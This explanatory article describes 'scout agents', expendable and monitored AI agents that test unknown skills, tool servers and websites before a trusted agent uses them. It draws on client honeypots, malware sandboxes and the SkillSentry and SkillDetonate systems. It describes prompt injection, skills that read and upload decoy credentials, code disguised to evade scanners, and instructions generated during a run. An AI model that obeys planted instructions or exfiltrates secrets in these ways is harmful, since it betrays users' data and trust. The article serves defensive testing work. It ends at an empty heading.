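# Scout agents: sending expendable AI agents ahead to test unknown tools, servers and websites

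## What a scout agent is

A scout agent is an expendable AI agent that an organisation sends to test an unknown tool, server or website before it lets a more trusted agent use it. The scout carries nothing worth stealing, and monitoring software records what it does. The organisation uses that record to decide whether the trusted agent may follow.

Suppose a company wants its agent to format documents, and an employee finds a suitable free add-on, written by a stranger, in a public catalogue. The company's regular agent handles real contracts and holds the password to the file store, so trying the add-on on it first would be risky. Instead, an engineer sets up a separate machine with a sample document and puts a fake cloud password in the folder where a real one would usually be. A throwaway agent loads the add-on and formats the sample while monitoring software logs every file it opens and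 every outside address it contacts. Formatting the sample doesn't require opening the password file, so if the agent opens it and then connects to an unfamiliar server, the company rejects the add-on. The company loses only a fake password and a few minutes of computing. A clean log would be weaker evidence, because it would cover only one task on one machine on one day.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains its testing system with much the same example, in which a formatter may read the document the user selected but should not look for unrelated credentials. The deployed agent is the one that does the real work afterwards, with real data and authority.

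### Agents, tools and skills

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. Agents run commands, edit files and use the network, typically with the privileges of the person who started them (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026, *AgentSpy*).

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as "search this database". The agent knows the tool by its name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments it accepts. A tool server is a program that offers such functions, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When an agent connects, the server sends its list of tools, and the model chooses among them by reading the descriptions. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung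 (2026) stress that these descriptions are free text that the protocol does not validate.

A server's operator can therefore build a tool that doesn't match its description. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value a tool call returns to the agent from the call's effects on the machine where the tool runs. By default, the protocol delivers only the value. If a weather tool returns a correct forecast but also copies a private folder, the agent sees only the forecast.

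The add-on in the company's case is a skill, a package of written instructions, scripts and files that gives an agent a new ability. The simplest skill, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, is a directory containing one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. The agent reads the names and descriptions of all its skills when it starts, and loads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to match it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes attacks placed in the scripts that the agent runs from attacks placed in the text that it reads and follows, which means a malicious skill may contain no malicious code.

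Installing a skill means copying its directory to where the agent looks for it. This gives the skill no new privileges, but lets it direct an agent that already has many. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13 percent could reach credentials. Those shares measure the access users hand over when they install skills, not how many skill authors meant harm. Authors can list tools in the skill file's header, which turns off confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves the others available, even though the list looks like a permission system.

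The last danger is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung note, cannot reliably tell them apart. *AgentBouncer* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the task description, from indirect injection, which arrives in a tool's output. Scouts mostly face indirect injection.

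Prompt injection also makes inspection risky. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed this with an agent that was checking an untrusted code library for security problems. Instructions planted for the agent to read let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. An organisation that asks its best-connected agent to inspect a suspicious package exposes that agent to this risk.

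### Reading code and running it

Static analysis examines a program or a skill without running it. It is fast and can cover every file in the package. A static scanner can find a line that opens a credential file, but it cannot show that the line will ever run, and harmless software often contains similar lines. Li and colleagues give the example of a client for an online service, which has to read its own access token and contact its own server to work.

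Dynamic analysis means running the item being tested and watching what it does. This normally happens in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container from which a program cannot reach real systems. Security engineers call running a suspect file in a sandbox "detonation". Testers often add decoys, such as fake credentials, files or accounts, and treat any use of them as a warning sign. The method is limited because it reveals only the behaviour that occurs during the run. For example, a skill that steals credentials only when it finds a particular kind of account will appear harmless in a sandbox that has no such account.

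The two methods are usually used together, with static analysis selecting which cases to run because it takes fewer resources. Pandey and colleagues describe how Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, used static analysis to flag 4,287 as suspicious, ran those in monitored containers with decoy credentials, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Two rates measure how well any such test works: the detection rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. GitHub Next's *Canary* is a filter that classifies untrusted text before a capable agent reads it. The developers tried several versions on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs. One version missed four harmful inputs and blocked three harmless ones, for a detection rate of 98.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.0 percent. GitHub Next treated a miss as a safety failure and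 a false alarm as a usability problem.

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds negligible, and in a test with equal numbers of good and bad items it is. Marketplaces are nothing like that. If a filter with the same rate screened the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, it would raise nearly a thousand false alarms, against 157 confirmed malicious skills. (The true number of malicious skills may be higher, since the team ran only the suspicious ones.)

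### The four conditions

A scout is an agent that someone sends into an unknown environment before the deployed agent. Its operator must be able to lose it without harm and must record what it does. The result must determine whether the deployed agent follows, or under what restrictions.

A scout is expendable if a completely successful attack on it takes nothing of value from the operator. The obvious precaution is to give it fake credentials and sample documents. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's 2020 catalogue of safeguards, already recommended test or dummy data over live data for developing and testing systems. The agent's memory is a less obvious risk. An injected instruction can stay in the text that an agent carries from one step to the next, so a scout that moves on to other work may take the attack with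 it. The operator therefore has to discard the agent's accumulated context along with the machine. Even then, only the operator is protected. *AgentBouncer* lists attacks on third parties among the things an intruder may want from a captured machine, and a scout with an open network connection could be used for such attacks.

Bühler and colleagues explain why an agent's own log of its reasoning, actions and results is poor evidence. If the agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log contains only the command that started the script, with no mention of the keys or the server that received them. The log also holds only what the agent reports about itself, and the test is needed because the agent may come under someone else's control. Their system therefore records from outside the agent, at the level of the operating system, where every program started,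 file opened and host contacted leaves a trace. This works for a skill, which runs on the tester's machine, and for a tool server if the tester hosts it. With a remote server or a website, the tester sees only requests and replies and has to guess at the rest.

A scout agent goes in before the working agent, which distinguishes scouting from checking afterwards. Despite its name, *SCOUT* (2026) describes checking. Its probing agent examines a computer after another agent has finished working there, and judges whether the work was complete and safe. This judgment is useful, but it comes too late to keep the working agent off that computer.

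The last condition, that a deployment depends on the result, sets scouting apart from research. Detonation chambers, the isolated environments in which an organisation opens suspect attachments and links, meet this condition because, by NIST's account, they exist to identify malicious code quickly and keep it away from users. Pandey and colleagues used similar machinery to measure how much authority skills bring into play, so they selected skills for sandbox runs without regard to prior suspicion. No particular company was waiting to install any of them. Their agents were therefore not strictly scouts, but their measurements still bear on scouting because the agent, the sandbox and the recording work in much the same way.

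### Names in use

There is no standard term for a scout agent. Pandey and colleagues use the term "detonation", and Bühler and colleagues discuss SkillDetonate, a system that audits a skill before a user installs it. Li and colleagues call their system a dynamic skill auditor. For tool servers, Zhou and colleagues use the phrase "probing before invocation". GitHub Next chose "canary", after the birds that miners took underground, although its filter only classifies text and has no tools for exploring.

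An older term from the web is "client honeypot", or "honeyclient". This is a client, usually a browser, that visits servers to find the ones that attack visitors, while its activity is recorded. NIST once called a safeguard in its catalogue "Honeyclients", according to CSF Tools' *SC-35*, and now calls it "External Malicious Code Identification". Searching for only one of these names will miss most of the relevant work.

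### Similar practices

Honeypots are the practice most easily confused with scouting, partly because both use bait. The older NIST text, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-26 HONEYPOTS*, defines them as components designed to be the target of attacks. A honeypot stays on its owner's network until an attacker comes, whereas a scout is sent to a place that someone else built. Honeypots have lately begun to catch AI agents too. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) presents a fake network service that greets an intruding agent, offers to help it and raises an alarm if the agent answers. Unlike that suspect agent, a scout belongs to the defender.

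The same goes for decoy credentials that a company leaves around its own systems. Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, explains how to add a fake tool server to the configuration file on a developer's machine, so that an intruder who reads the file and tries the server sets off an alert. A fake password in a scout's sandbox may be identical to one on the developer's machine, but it can incriminate the one component under test rather than an unknown intruder.

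Scouting differs from a canary release, in which a software company gives a new version of its own program to a small share of users and watches for faults before everyone gets it. The company is testing new software in a familiar environment, whereas a scout's operator is testing the environment and wants to know the agent well enough to attribute anything strange to the environment.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, also puts agents among hostile tools. Red Hat (2026) describes MiDojo, which places a layer of fake tools between an agent and the outside world. Each fake tool can pass on real data, insert an attack into the reply or record what the agent does. The tester controls the attack and wants to learn how well the agent resists it, whereas a tester using a scout wants to learn whether there is an attack.

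Static scanners are used to answer the same question as scouts about the same object, but they never run it. A scanner's findings often determine which skills a scout will try and what the tester should watch for, so the two are better thought of as stages of one inspection than as alternatives.

### Hard cases

*mcpbait*, a testing tool whose version 0.2.0 appeared in September 2026, imitates a malicious tool server so that people can find out whether their own agent can be tricked. It sets up a workspace with fake credentials, lets the agent do ordinary work, logs every call and produces a score that can block a release. All four conditions can hold here, since the agent risks nothing real, the tool records its calls to the server, the test comes before deployment, and the result can affect the release. But the environment is not unknown, because the tester knows exactly what the server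 will do. This makes the test red teaming, so the definition has to include the phrase "unknown environment" alongside the four conditions.

The *mcpbait* documentation describes a limit that also applies to scouts. A fake credential in the server's log proves a leak, but the log looks the same whether an agent noticed the attack and declined or never noticed anything. Because agents behave differently from run to run, one clean run does not count as a pass.

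A web crawler that only indexes pages is not a scout, although it is expendable, keeps a copy of everything it fetches and often arrives long before any agent does. In April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted prompt injections. According to the security company Sophos, Google found a range of them, from pranks to attempts to steal data, and a 32 percent rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The crawler that filled the archive had stored the pages without acting on them, and no one's decision to deploy an agent depended on the outcome. Google's search was a very large static analysis, which could find the text of an attack but not show what a given agent would have done after reading it.

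The hardest agent to classify is one that has few privileges but stays in service. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a permanent pair: a planner that reads untrusted documents and can only suggest actions, and a worker that carries out authorised actions and sees only labelled summaries of what the planner read. The planner resembles a scout in that it meets the danger first and has little power. But it isn't discarded after each document, and it never clears a document for the worker to read. *L3M* (2026) comes a little closer with a "quarantined reader", a fresh agent without network access or project files that reads one web page and answers one question about it. Like the worker, though, the main agent never reads the original and acts on the answer instead.

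Zhou and colleagues' scheme comes closest to using a scout. The agent makes trial calls to a new tool server, with invented arguments in place of user data, and the system rejects the server if too many replies look malicious or don't match the tools' descriptions. The trial happens before real use, leaves a record, and determines whether the system trusts the server. The invented arguments protect the user's data, but the same agent then uses the server, so an attack that takes hold during the trial has already reached the deployed agent. If the operator made the trial calls from a separate copy of the agent and deleted it afterwards, that copy would be a scout.

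## Earlier inspectors: client honeypots, malware sandboxes and crawlers

By 2005, security researchers were sending programs to web pages ahead of people. The main worry was the drive-by download, in which a web page uses a flaw in the visitor's browser to install software without the visitor's consent. An ordinary honeypot can't catch such a page, because the page attacks only its visitors. The Register (2005) reported that Yi-Min Wang, a researcher at Microsoft, thought automated visitors could one day patrol the web and find dangerous areas before users reached them.

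Kathy Wang released the first open-source honeyclient in 2005 and described it in *Using Honeyclients to Detect New Attacks*. It was a pair of scripts that drove Internet Explorer from page to page. To her surprise, the pornography and drug sites she tried weren't malicious, and she concluded that very little was known about where the attacks were.

### One visit, step by step

Capture-HPC is a typical client honeypot. Victoria University of Wellington developed it with the New Zealand branch of the Honeynet Project, a non-profit group of security researchers. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2008) describes how it works. Each visit starts with a clean copy of Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Capture-HPC opens a real browser at one address. As the page loads, it records which files change, which programs start or stop, and which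 entries change in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The operators list normal changes in advance, such as the browser saving images to its cache, and the software ignores them. Capture-HPC treats any other change as a successful attack, logs it, and restores the clean copy of Windows before going to the next address.

Kathy Wang's honeyclient instead checked the machine's files and registry for changes after each page it visited. To detect changed files, it compared their checksums, short numbers derived from each file's contents, with those it had computed beforehand.

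*Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes Microsoft's version, called HoneyMonkey after "monkey programs", which operate other software the way a person would. HoneyMonkey never clicked on anything, so it never agreed to install a program. It could therefore treat any new program file outside the browser's own folders as a sign of attack, without knowing what the attack looked like. Each visit lasted two minutes, a compromise between catching slow attacks and checking more pages. Each machine opened up to ten pages at once, which let it check 3,000 to 4,000 addresses a day. If something changed, HoneyMonkey reopened the pages one at a time to find the one responsible.

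### Real and simulated browsers

Capture-HPC and HoneyMonkey are high-interaction client honeypots, which run a real browser and let the attack succeed. A low-interaction client honeypot only imitates a browser, and usually searches what it downloads for patterns from known attacks. It is faster, but it can miss attacks that nobody has catalogued, and its imitation may not be good enough to trigger an attack.

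*Analyzing Attacks on Client-Side Honeypots from Representative Malicious Web Sites* (Foley, Rowe and Nguyen, 2022) cites an earlier comparison on 20,000 sites. HoneyC, a low-interaction design, found malware on 1.8 percent of them, and Capture-HPC found it on 2.3 percent. SiteAdvisor, a rating service that apparently also used reports of spam and phishing, flagged 4.6 percent, so visits alone probably missed many harmful sites.

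Foley and colleagues tested Thug, a low-interaction client that can imitate 42 types of browser, on 99 known exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw). Thug detected 85 of them and missed one, and the other 13 failed to run properly. But the researchers had picked many of the exploits because Thug already had code for detecting them, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect new attacks.

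Even a honeypot that runs a real browser can miss an attack. *Study on High Interaction Client Honeypot for Infiltrative Intrusion Detection* (Akiyama, 2013) compared low- and high-interaction designs and chose the high-interaction one for a system called Marionette, but noted that exploits that corrupt a program's memory work only some of the time. Marionette therefore looked for signs of attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

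### How HoneyMonkey isolated new attacks

A changed file shows that a page attacked the machine, but not which flaw it used. HoneyMonkey narrowed down the possible flaws by opening the same page on machines with different numbers of patches (fixes for known flaws).

HoneyMonkey first used a group of unpatched machines, which almost any attack could infect, to visit a long list of addresses. When a page infected one of them, a second unpatched group followed the page's redirects (automatic hand-offs from one address to another) to find out which sites supplied the attack. A third group, with all or nearly all of Microsoft's patches, then kept revisiting every page identified so far. If a page infected a fully patched machine, it had to be using a flaw that Microsoft hadn't fixed.

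In May and June 2005, Wang and colleagues used unpatched machines to check 16,190 suspicious addresses and found 207 malicious pages. Following the redirects raised the total to 752. Of these, 688 could infect an early version of Windows XP and 204 could infect a later version without patches. Only 17 could infect the later version with patches up to early 2005, and none could infect it when it was fully patched.

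That changed in early July, when one of the 752 pages infected a fully patched machine. The page exploited a flaw in the Windows component javaprxy.dll that was public but had no patch. Microsoft's security team had received no earlier report of anyone exploiting it. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 pages switched to the new attack, 25 of them by redirecting visitors to a single site. The researchers found both the attack and this site, which was new to them, by monitoring pages they already knew were malicious.

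The researchers also checked the million most popular addresses according to a search engine. They found 710 malicious pages, or 0.07 percent, compared with 1.3 percent on the suspicious list. Eleven of the 710 were among the 10,000 most popular.

### The Honeynet survey

In the first half of May 2007, the Honeynet Project used Capture-HPC to visit 302,812 addresses, and 306 of them, about one in a thousand, took control of the machine. The researchers had sorted the addresses by type, and every type included at least one malicious page. The rate was highest for adult pages, at 0.57 percent, and lowest for sponsored search links, at 0.02 percent. This may explain Kathy Wang's puzzling result, since even a tester who visited a hundred adult pages would be more likely than not to meet no attack.

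These rates were for an unusually vulnerable browser, Internet Explorer 6 without recent patches. The Honeynet Project later took 2,289 addresses that had attacked its machines in this or other tests and opened them in a fully patched copy of the same browser. None of the attacks worked. The researchers also revisited the roughly 30,000 adult pages with early versions of Firefox and Opera, and again no attack succeeded, so a tester who used only Firefox would have judged all of those pages safe.

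The results also went out of date quickly. Only 180 of the 306 pages still attacked after two weeks, and 109 after three. Some attacked on one visit but not the next, which the researchers suspected was a way of avoiding client honeypots.

Capture-HPC couldn't detect attacks that leave the machine unchanged, and the Honeynet Project excluded these from the survey. One example is phishing, in which a page imitates a trusted site to get visitors to type in their passwords.

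### What a malware sandbox records

A malware sandbox applies the same method to a file. It records which other files the file writes, which settings it changes, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts.

The Honeynet Project published this kind of record for malware from an Italian fan site for the jazz pianist Keith Jarrett. The browser saved a program and started it. That program put a second one in a Windows system folder, and the second downloaded a third, which installed a component that would start whenever the machine did. The log recorded which program was responsible for each step, but not what the malware was for. The researchers learned that from the network traffic, which showed the malware sending whatever the user entered in web forms to a remote server. They couldn't decode the messages, but elsewhere on the web they found readable files in the same format that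 contained mostly account names and passwords.

Running a file can reveal an attack that a scanner misses because the code is disguised. Attackers often scramble their code so that it won't match the patterns a scanner looks for. The code has to include instructions for unscrambling itself before the computer can use it, and once it runs it does the same things as the undisguised version. On the Jarrett site, the scrambled code was an invisible frame that loaded the attack from another server. Capture-HPC could detect the attack by noticing a new program on the disk, without having to recognise or undo the scrambling as a scanner would.

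*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), a Google study, called a page malicious only if it made suspicious changes to the machine visiting it and at least one antivirus program recognised something the page had sent. Between January and October 2007, the study found 3.4 million such pages and almost as many that made suspicious changes without setting off any antivirus program. Some of those may have been harmless, but the antivirus programs probably missed a large number of attacks.

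The restrictions that make a sandbox safe can interfere with the test. Kathy Wang warned that limiting outgoing traffic, which protects other people's computers, also keeps the malware from working properly. If a malicious program can't download its next part, the analyst never sees what that part does. The Honeynet Project compromised by allowing web traffic and blocking everything else.

### Crawlers that checked pages for users

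Opening every page on the web in a real browser for two minutes would take far too long. Moshchuk and colleagues' *A Crawler based Study of Spyware in the Web* covered 18 million addresses in May 2005, but it mostly looked for links to spyware and tested only 45,000 addresses for drive-by downloads.

Google had an advantage because its search engine already kept copies of most pages. *The Ghost In The Browser*, by Provos, McNamee and colleagues, describes measurements that began in March 2006. Software first searched the stored copies for warning signs, such as heavily scrambled code or a frame that pointed to a known malware server. Virtual machines then opened the suspicious pages in Internet Explorer and recorded what changed. Of about 4.5 million pages opened this way, around 450,000 installed software automatically. The HoneyMonkey team mainly supplied leads to Microsoft's lawyers and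 engineers, but Google used its results to put warnings next to harmful sites in its search results, where people would see them before visiting.

By the time of the 2008 report, the first step covered about a billion pages a day. Google set it to wrongly flag one harmless page in a thousand, or roughly a million a day, which was about as many as the virtual machines could open. At that setting it caught only about 60 percent of malicious pages. To partly make up for this, Google also opened a random sample of pages and any that users reported. Even so, about 1.3 percent of searches returned at least one malicious page.

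A single check was not enough, because a harmless page could later become malicious. *The Ghost In The Browser* describes a free visitor counter that worked normally from 2002 until 2006, when it began attacking everyone who visited a page that used it.

Smaller organisations could do something similar. Christian Seifert, one of Capture-HPC's developers, told Dark Reading (2008) that an administrator could use the software to check every web address that arrived by email.

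### Browser extensions and voice apps

Browser extensions raise much the same problem as agent skills. Strangers write them, users install them from a public catalogue, and they can often see whatever the user does online. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) tested 48,332 Chrome extensions, nearly all from the official store.

An extension may do nothing until the browser loads a particular page, so the researchers tested each one on addresses found in its own files and on popular sites that malicious extensions were known to target. They also built "HoneyPages", which create page elements, such as a login form, when an extension looks for them. Finally, they simulated requests to a million popular sites to see how each extension would respond, which took less than ten seconds on average.

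The system, called Hulk, classified 130 extensions as malicious and 4,712 as suspicious. The test couldn't settle many of the suspicious cases. Some loaded code from another server, where its owner could change it at any time. Others requested files that no longer existed and might once have been harmful. More than 3,000 extensions loaded code while running, so no scan of the original package could have covered everything they did. Permissions were little help, because malicious and suspicious extensions requested much the same ones as harmless extensions.

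Hulk wrongly flagged an extension for closing Chrome's settings page. Malicious extensions do this to stop users from removing them, but this one was only meant to keep users to a single open tab. Hulk could also miss malicious extensions, because a HoneyPage could fail to provoke one that checked for several details in turn, and the researchers didn't try to catch extensions whose behavior varied by location or time.

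Apps for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are called skills, but they are different from the packages of instructions, also called skills, that AI agents load. Their code typically runs on the developer's server. As Young, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SkillDetective*, outsiders therefore can't read the code and have to talk to the app to find out what it does.

In *SkillExplorer*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a system that held these conversations automatically, working out what each app was asking and giving a suitable answer to keep the conversation going. They tested 30,801 apps, 28,904 from Amazon and 1,897 from Google. They found 1,141 that asked for private information without following the marketplaces' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop.

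Young and colleagues borrowed much of this method for their own system and gave it invented user profiles so it could answer questions about its name, age or address. They treated each conversation as a branching tree. To try answering "no" instead of "yes", the system had to restart the conversation, so a complicated app could take many conversations to explore.

### What carries over to AI agents

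Much of this applies to scout agents, including the clean machine and the reset after each visit. Hulk's HoneyPages show why a tester should supply whatever a malicious component might look for. The Firefox result suggests that a scout should resemble the deployed agent as closely as possible, because an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

HoneyMonkey's rule for recognising an attack is harder to reuse for scout agents. It could treat any new program as hostile because it never gave permission to install one. An AI agent creates files and starts programs as part of its normal work, so a changed file is weak evidence of an attack.

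An attack written in plain language may not change any files. Suppose a purchasing agent reads on a web page that company policy requires it to use a particular supplier, and believes it. The page hasn't exploited a browser flaw or installed anything, and the order looks like any other. A fully patched machine wouldn't help, because the agent's job is to read text and act on it.

Phishing is the closest older equivalent, because it works by persuading the reader, and Capture-HPC couldn't detect it. SkillExplorer came closer to what a scout's operator needs, since it judged apps by what they asked for, but it could compare those requests with the marketplaces' written rules. A scout's operator often has only the task to go by. To tell whether the task or the suspect component led the scout to open a password file, the operator needs to know what the same agent does on the same task without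 the component.

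## Testing skills with decoys and control runs

Li and colleagues designed SkillSentry to make that comparison. It runs the same agent on the same task with and without the skill, both on a machine with no bait and on one with a single decoy. The runs without the skill are the control runs.

Earlier testers had people decide whether the skill was to blame. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers reviewed every sandbox run that set off an alarm.

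### Planning a test

SkillSentry first reads the skill's description, the user's input and the operator's policy, and draws up what Li and colleagues call a capability contract. This lists the resources the task requires, what the skill may do with them, and the output it should produce. A document formatter's contract would cover reading the chosen document and saving a formatted copy. The skill's author can't widen the contract by asking for more permissions, because SkillSentry includes a permission only if the task needs it.

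SkillSentry then searches the package for anything that might go beyond the contract and writes a test plan for each suspicion. Suppose the formatter comes with a script that looks for a cloud password and uploads it. The plan would specify what should trigger the script (a password file in the usual folder), what the script would do, why formatting doesn't require it, and what record would prove that the upload had finished. Each point has to cite something in the package. A language model, the "semantic critic", discards any plan that the cited lines don't support, but it isn't used to reach the verdict.

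SkillSentry then builds two test environments. The "ordinary world" contains only what the task requires. The "honey world" adds the smallest extra item that the plan calls for, here a fake cloud password with a unique marking. Adding many kinds of bait would make it harder to tell which item had changed the skill's behaviour. If a run shows that the script also checks for something else, such as a particular settings file, SkillSentry adds that file to the next test, but only when both the package and the log support the addition.

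### The four runs

For the formatter, the results might look like this:

| | Ordinary world (document only) | Honey world (document and fake password) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the skill** | The agent reads the document and saves a formatted copy. | The agent reads the document and saves a formatted copy. |
| **With the skill** | The agent does the same. The script looks for a password file and finds none. | The agent does the same. The script reads the fake password and uploads it to an unfamiliar server. |

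All four runs use the same task, agent and budget. SkillSentry records every tool call, its result, and any change to the machine. Within each world, it then removes everything from the skill's run that also happened in the control run. In the ordinary world, this leaves only a search that finds no file, which doesn't count because it has no effect. In the honey world, it leaves the reading of the password and the upload. The difference between the two worlds shows that the password set off the script.

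The control runs matter because agents can do unexpected things even without the skill. An agent might open every file in the folder before it formats anything. It would then read the fake password with or without the skill, so SkillSentry would disregard both reads. The ordinary world, which has no decoy, matters because some attacks don't depend on one. If the formatter uploaded the user's document to a stranger's server, it would do so in both worlds, and the tester would know that the decoy hadn't caused it.

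This is why Li and colleagues don't treat touching a decoy as a violation by itself. Before SkillSentry reports a violation, a second check has to confirm that the effect happened only with the skill, that it was completed, and that something in the package explains it. Failed commands and the agent's own description of what it did don't count. A final review checks whether the task legitimately needed the action, as when a client for an online service reads its own access token. This review can withdraw a finding but can't add one.

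The comparison is imperfect because agents vary from run to run. An agent might happen to open the password file in the run with the skill and not in the control run, and the tester would wrongly blame the skill. Li and colleagues repeated suspicious actions in their worked cases to confirm them. That helps to rule out a fluke in the run with the skill, but a fluke in the control run could still mislead the tester.

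### Three verdicts

SkillSentry reports UNSAFE if the skill caused at least one completed effect that is explained by the package and falls outside the contract. It reports NO VERIFIED VIOLATION if it completed all the required tests and found no such effect. It reports UNRESOLVED if it couldn't make a suspected behaviour happen. The formatter would get UNRESOLVED if its script crashed before reaching the password search.

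NO VERIFIED VIOLATION is a weaker claim than "safe", because SkillSentry tests only for the possible violations it flagged when reading the package. UNRESOLVED is weaker still, and an operator who treats it as a pass loses the benefit of a separate verdict.

Li and colleagues describe three harmful skills that SkillSentry caught and Skill Vetter approved. Skill Vetter is a set of instructions for having a language model review a package without running it. One of the skills, Oura Briefing, was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming. The skill deleted the decoys anyway, while those in the control run survived.

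Another skill, Mission Control, was described as a read-only monitoring dashboard. Its package included an optional setup script that let every user of the machine write to a shared log folder. SkillSentry created such a folder and ran the script, which changed the folder's permissions. A careless programmer could have written the same line, so the test is better evidence that the skill exceeded its description than that its author meant harm.

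The third skill, EmotionWise, needed no decoy. It sent text to an online service that scored the emotions in it, as advertised, and SkillSentry accepted this request as part of the task. But during the same run, the skill also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. None of this happened in the control run without the skill.

### How well SkillSentry works

Li and colleagues tested SkillSentry on three collections of skills and then on harmful skills disguised in four different ways:

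| Test set | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | 99.5% | no harmless skills included |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| Disguised with POISE | 98.4% | 6.7% |
| Disguised with SkillCloak (structural) | 100% | 18.0% |
| Disguised with SkillCloak (packing) | 100% | 8.0% |
| Disguised in the style of VulMask | 76.0% | 0% |

SkillSentry's main advantage over scanners that only read the package was fewer false alarms. On SkillTrustBench, Cisco's scanner with a language model detected slightly more of the harmful skills (97.0 percent) than SkillSentry did, but also flagged 53.7 percent of the harmless ones. On MalSkillBench, though, Skill Vetter detected 98.7 percent of harmful skills with a false-positive rate of 3.9 percent, arguably a better result than SkillSentry's.

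SkillSentry's false-positive rate averaged 8.18 percent in the tests with disguised skills, about two and a half times its average on the standard collections. The 18 percent figure is consistent with nine false alarms among 50 harmless skills. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 31 percent.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,214 of its 3,944 malicious skills, and kept only the generated skills whose harmful behaviour occurred in a monitored sandbox. Its results probably favour testers that run skills, because it left out generated attacks that stayed dormant in the sandbox. About 95 percent of the attacks placed in code passed this check, but only 76 percent of those placed in the written instructions did.

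### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues also removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time. Performance fell most when they ran skills without first reading the package for clues. This version raised no false alarms, but it detected only 8 percent of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench and 4 percent on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely met the conditions that set off the attacks. An operator who only gives a scout routine work and waits for trouble is therefore likely to miss nearly all attacks of this kind.

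Reading the package without running it did much better, detecting 80 and 84 percent. Running the skills with package-based plans but no decoys detected the same percentages. Both methods detected much less than the full system.

The other parts mostly reduced false alarms. Across the two collections, the false-positive rate averaged 3.2 percent for the full system and 10 percent without the control runs. It was 34 percent when SkillSentry did not have to confirm that a suspicious action had been completed. These differences may be imprecise because the samples were possibly small. Most of the rates in this experiment are multiples of 4 percent, which would be consistent with testing about 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills from each collection.

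SkillSentry uses language models to write the tests and judge the results. Scores averaged 93.6 percent when the same model did both jobs and 73.9 percent when two different models did them. Li and colleagues think this is because a judge that interprets the contract differently from the test writer can misread a revealing log.

On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill, compared with 51 for Cisco's scanner with a language model. It also fed its model about 190,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per skill, roughly 20 times as many as Cisco's scanner. This is practical for a skill that a company is about to install, but checking a whole marketplace this way would be slow and expensive.

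### Following a secret with markers

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cloak and Detonate* that a skill's author can usually disguise an attack well enough to get past scanners that only read the package. But to steal a password, the skill still has to read it and send it somewhere, so their tool, SkillDetonate, runs the skill once and tracks where the data goes.

When a program in the sandbox opens one of the skill's own files, SkillDetonate returns it unchanged. If the file is on a list of sensitive ones, such as those that hold private keys, SkillDetonate returns a marker (a meaningless label like "#data7") in place of the secret. For any other file, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

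SkillDetonate then tracks where the marked data goes. Suppose the formatter's script reads the password file and saves a compressed copy, which a second program uploads. A search of the upload for "#data7" would find nothing, because compression has scrambled the label. SkillDetonate can still trace the data, even if it's also encrypted, because it records that the script read marked data and marks every file the script writes afterwards. The second program reads one of those files, so SkillDetonate treats its upload as marked too.

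The agent itself is harder to track, because a secret can pass through its text as well as through files. It might read a password in one step and type it into a command several steps later. An ordinary system monitor records the file being read and the command being run, but not the connection between them. The agent, however, sees only the label "#data7" in place of a real password, so if "#data7" turns up in a command, it must have come from the sensitive file.

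This method can mark too much. If a program reads a secret and later writes an unrelated file, SkillDetonate marks that file as well.

Two rules determine the verdict. One prohibits sending data from a sensitive file to any outside address that the operator hasn't approved. The other limits where the skill may write files once the agent has read the skill, and forbids it to install or run programs from untrusted sources. These rules are simpler than a capability contract, which SkillSentry has to work out for each skill, but the operator has to maintain the lists of sensitive files, approved addresses and permitted folders. A skill that legitimately sends a token to its own service would break the first rule if the token's file were listed as sensitive and the service weren't approved. The system also has no control run, so it can't subtract what the agent would have done without the skill.

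### Instructions that appear during the run

Some skills generate new instructions for the agent while running, so the package a scanner reads may contain only harmless text and a program that produces the malicious instructions later.

SkillDetonate monitors the skill's folder for new instruction files. When one appears, it passes the text to the agent in the same session, as if the file had been part of the original package. The agent can then act on the instructions while SkillDetonate records the effects. A tester who ran only the original instructions might miss the attack.

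### How well SkillDetonate works

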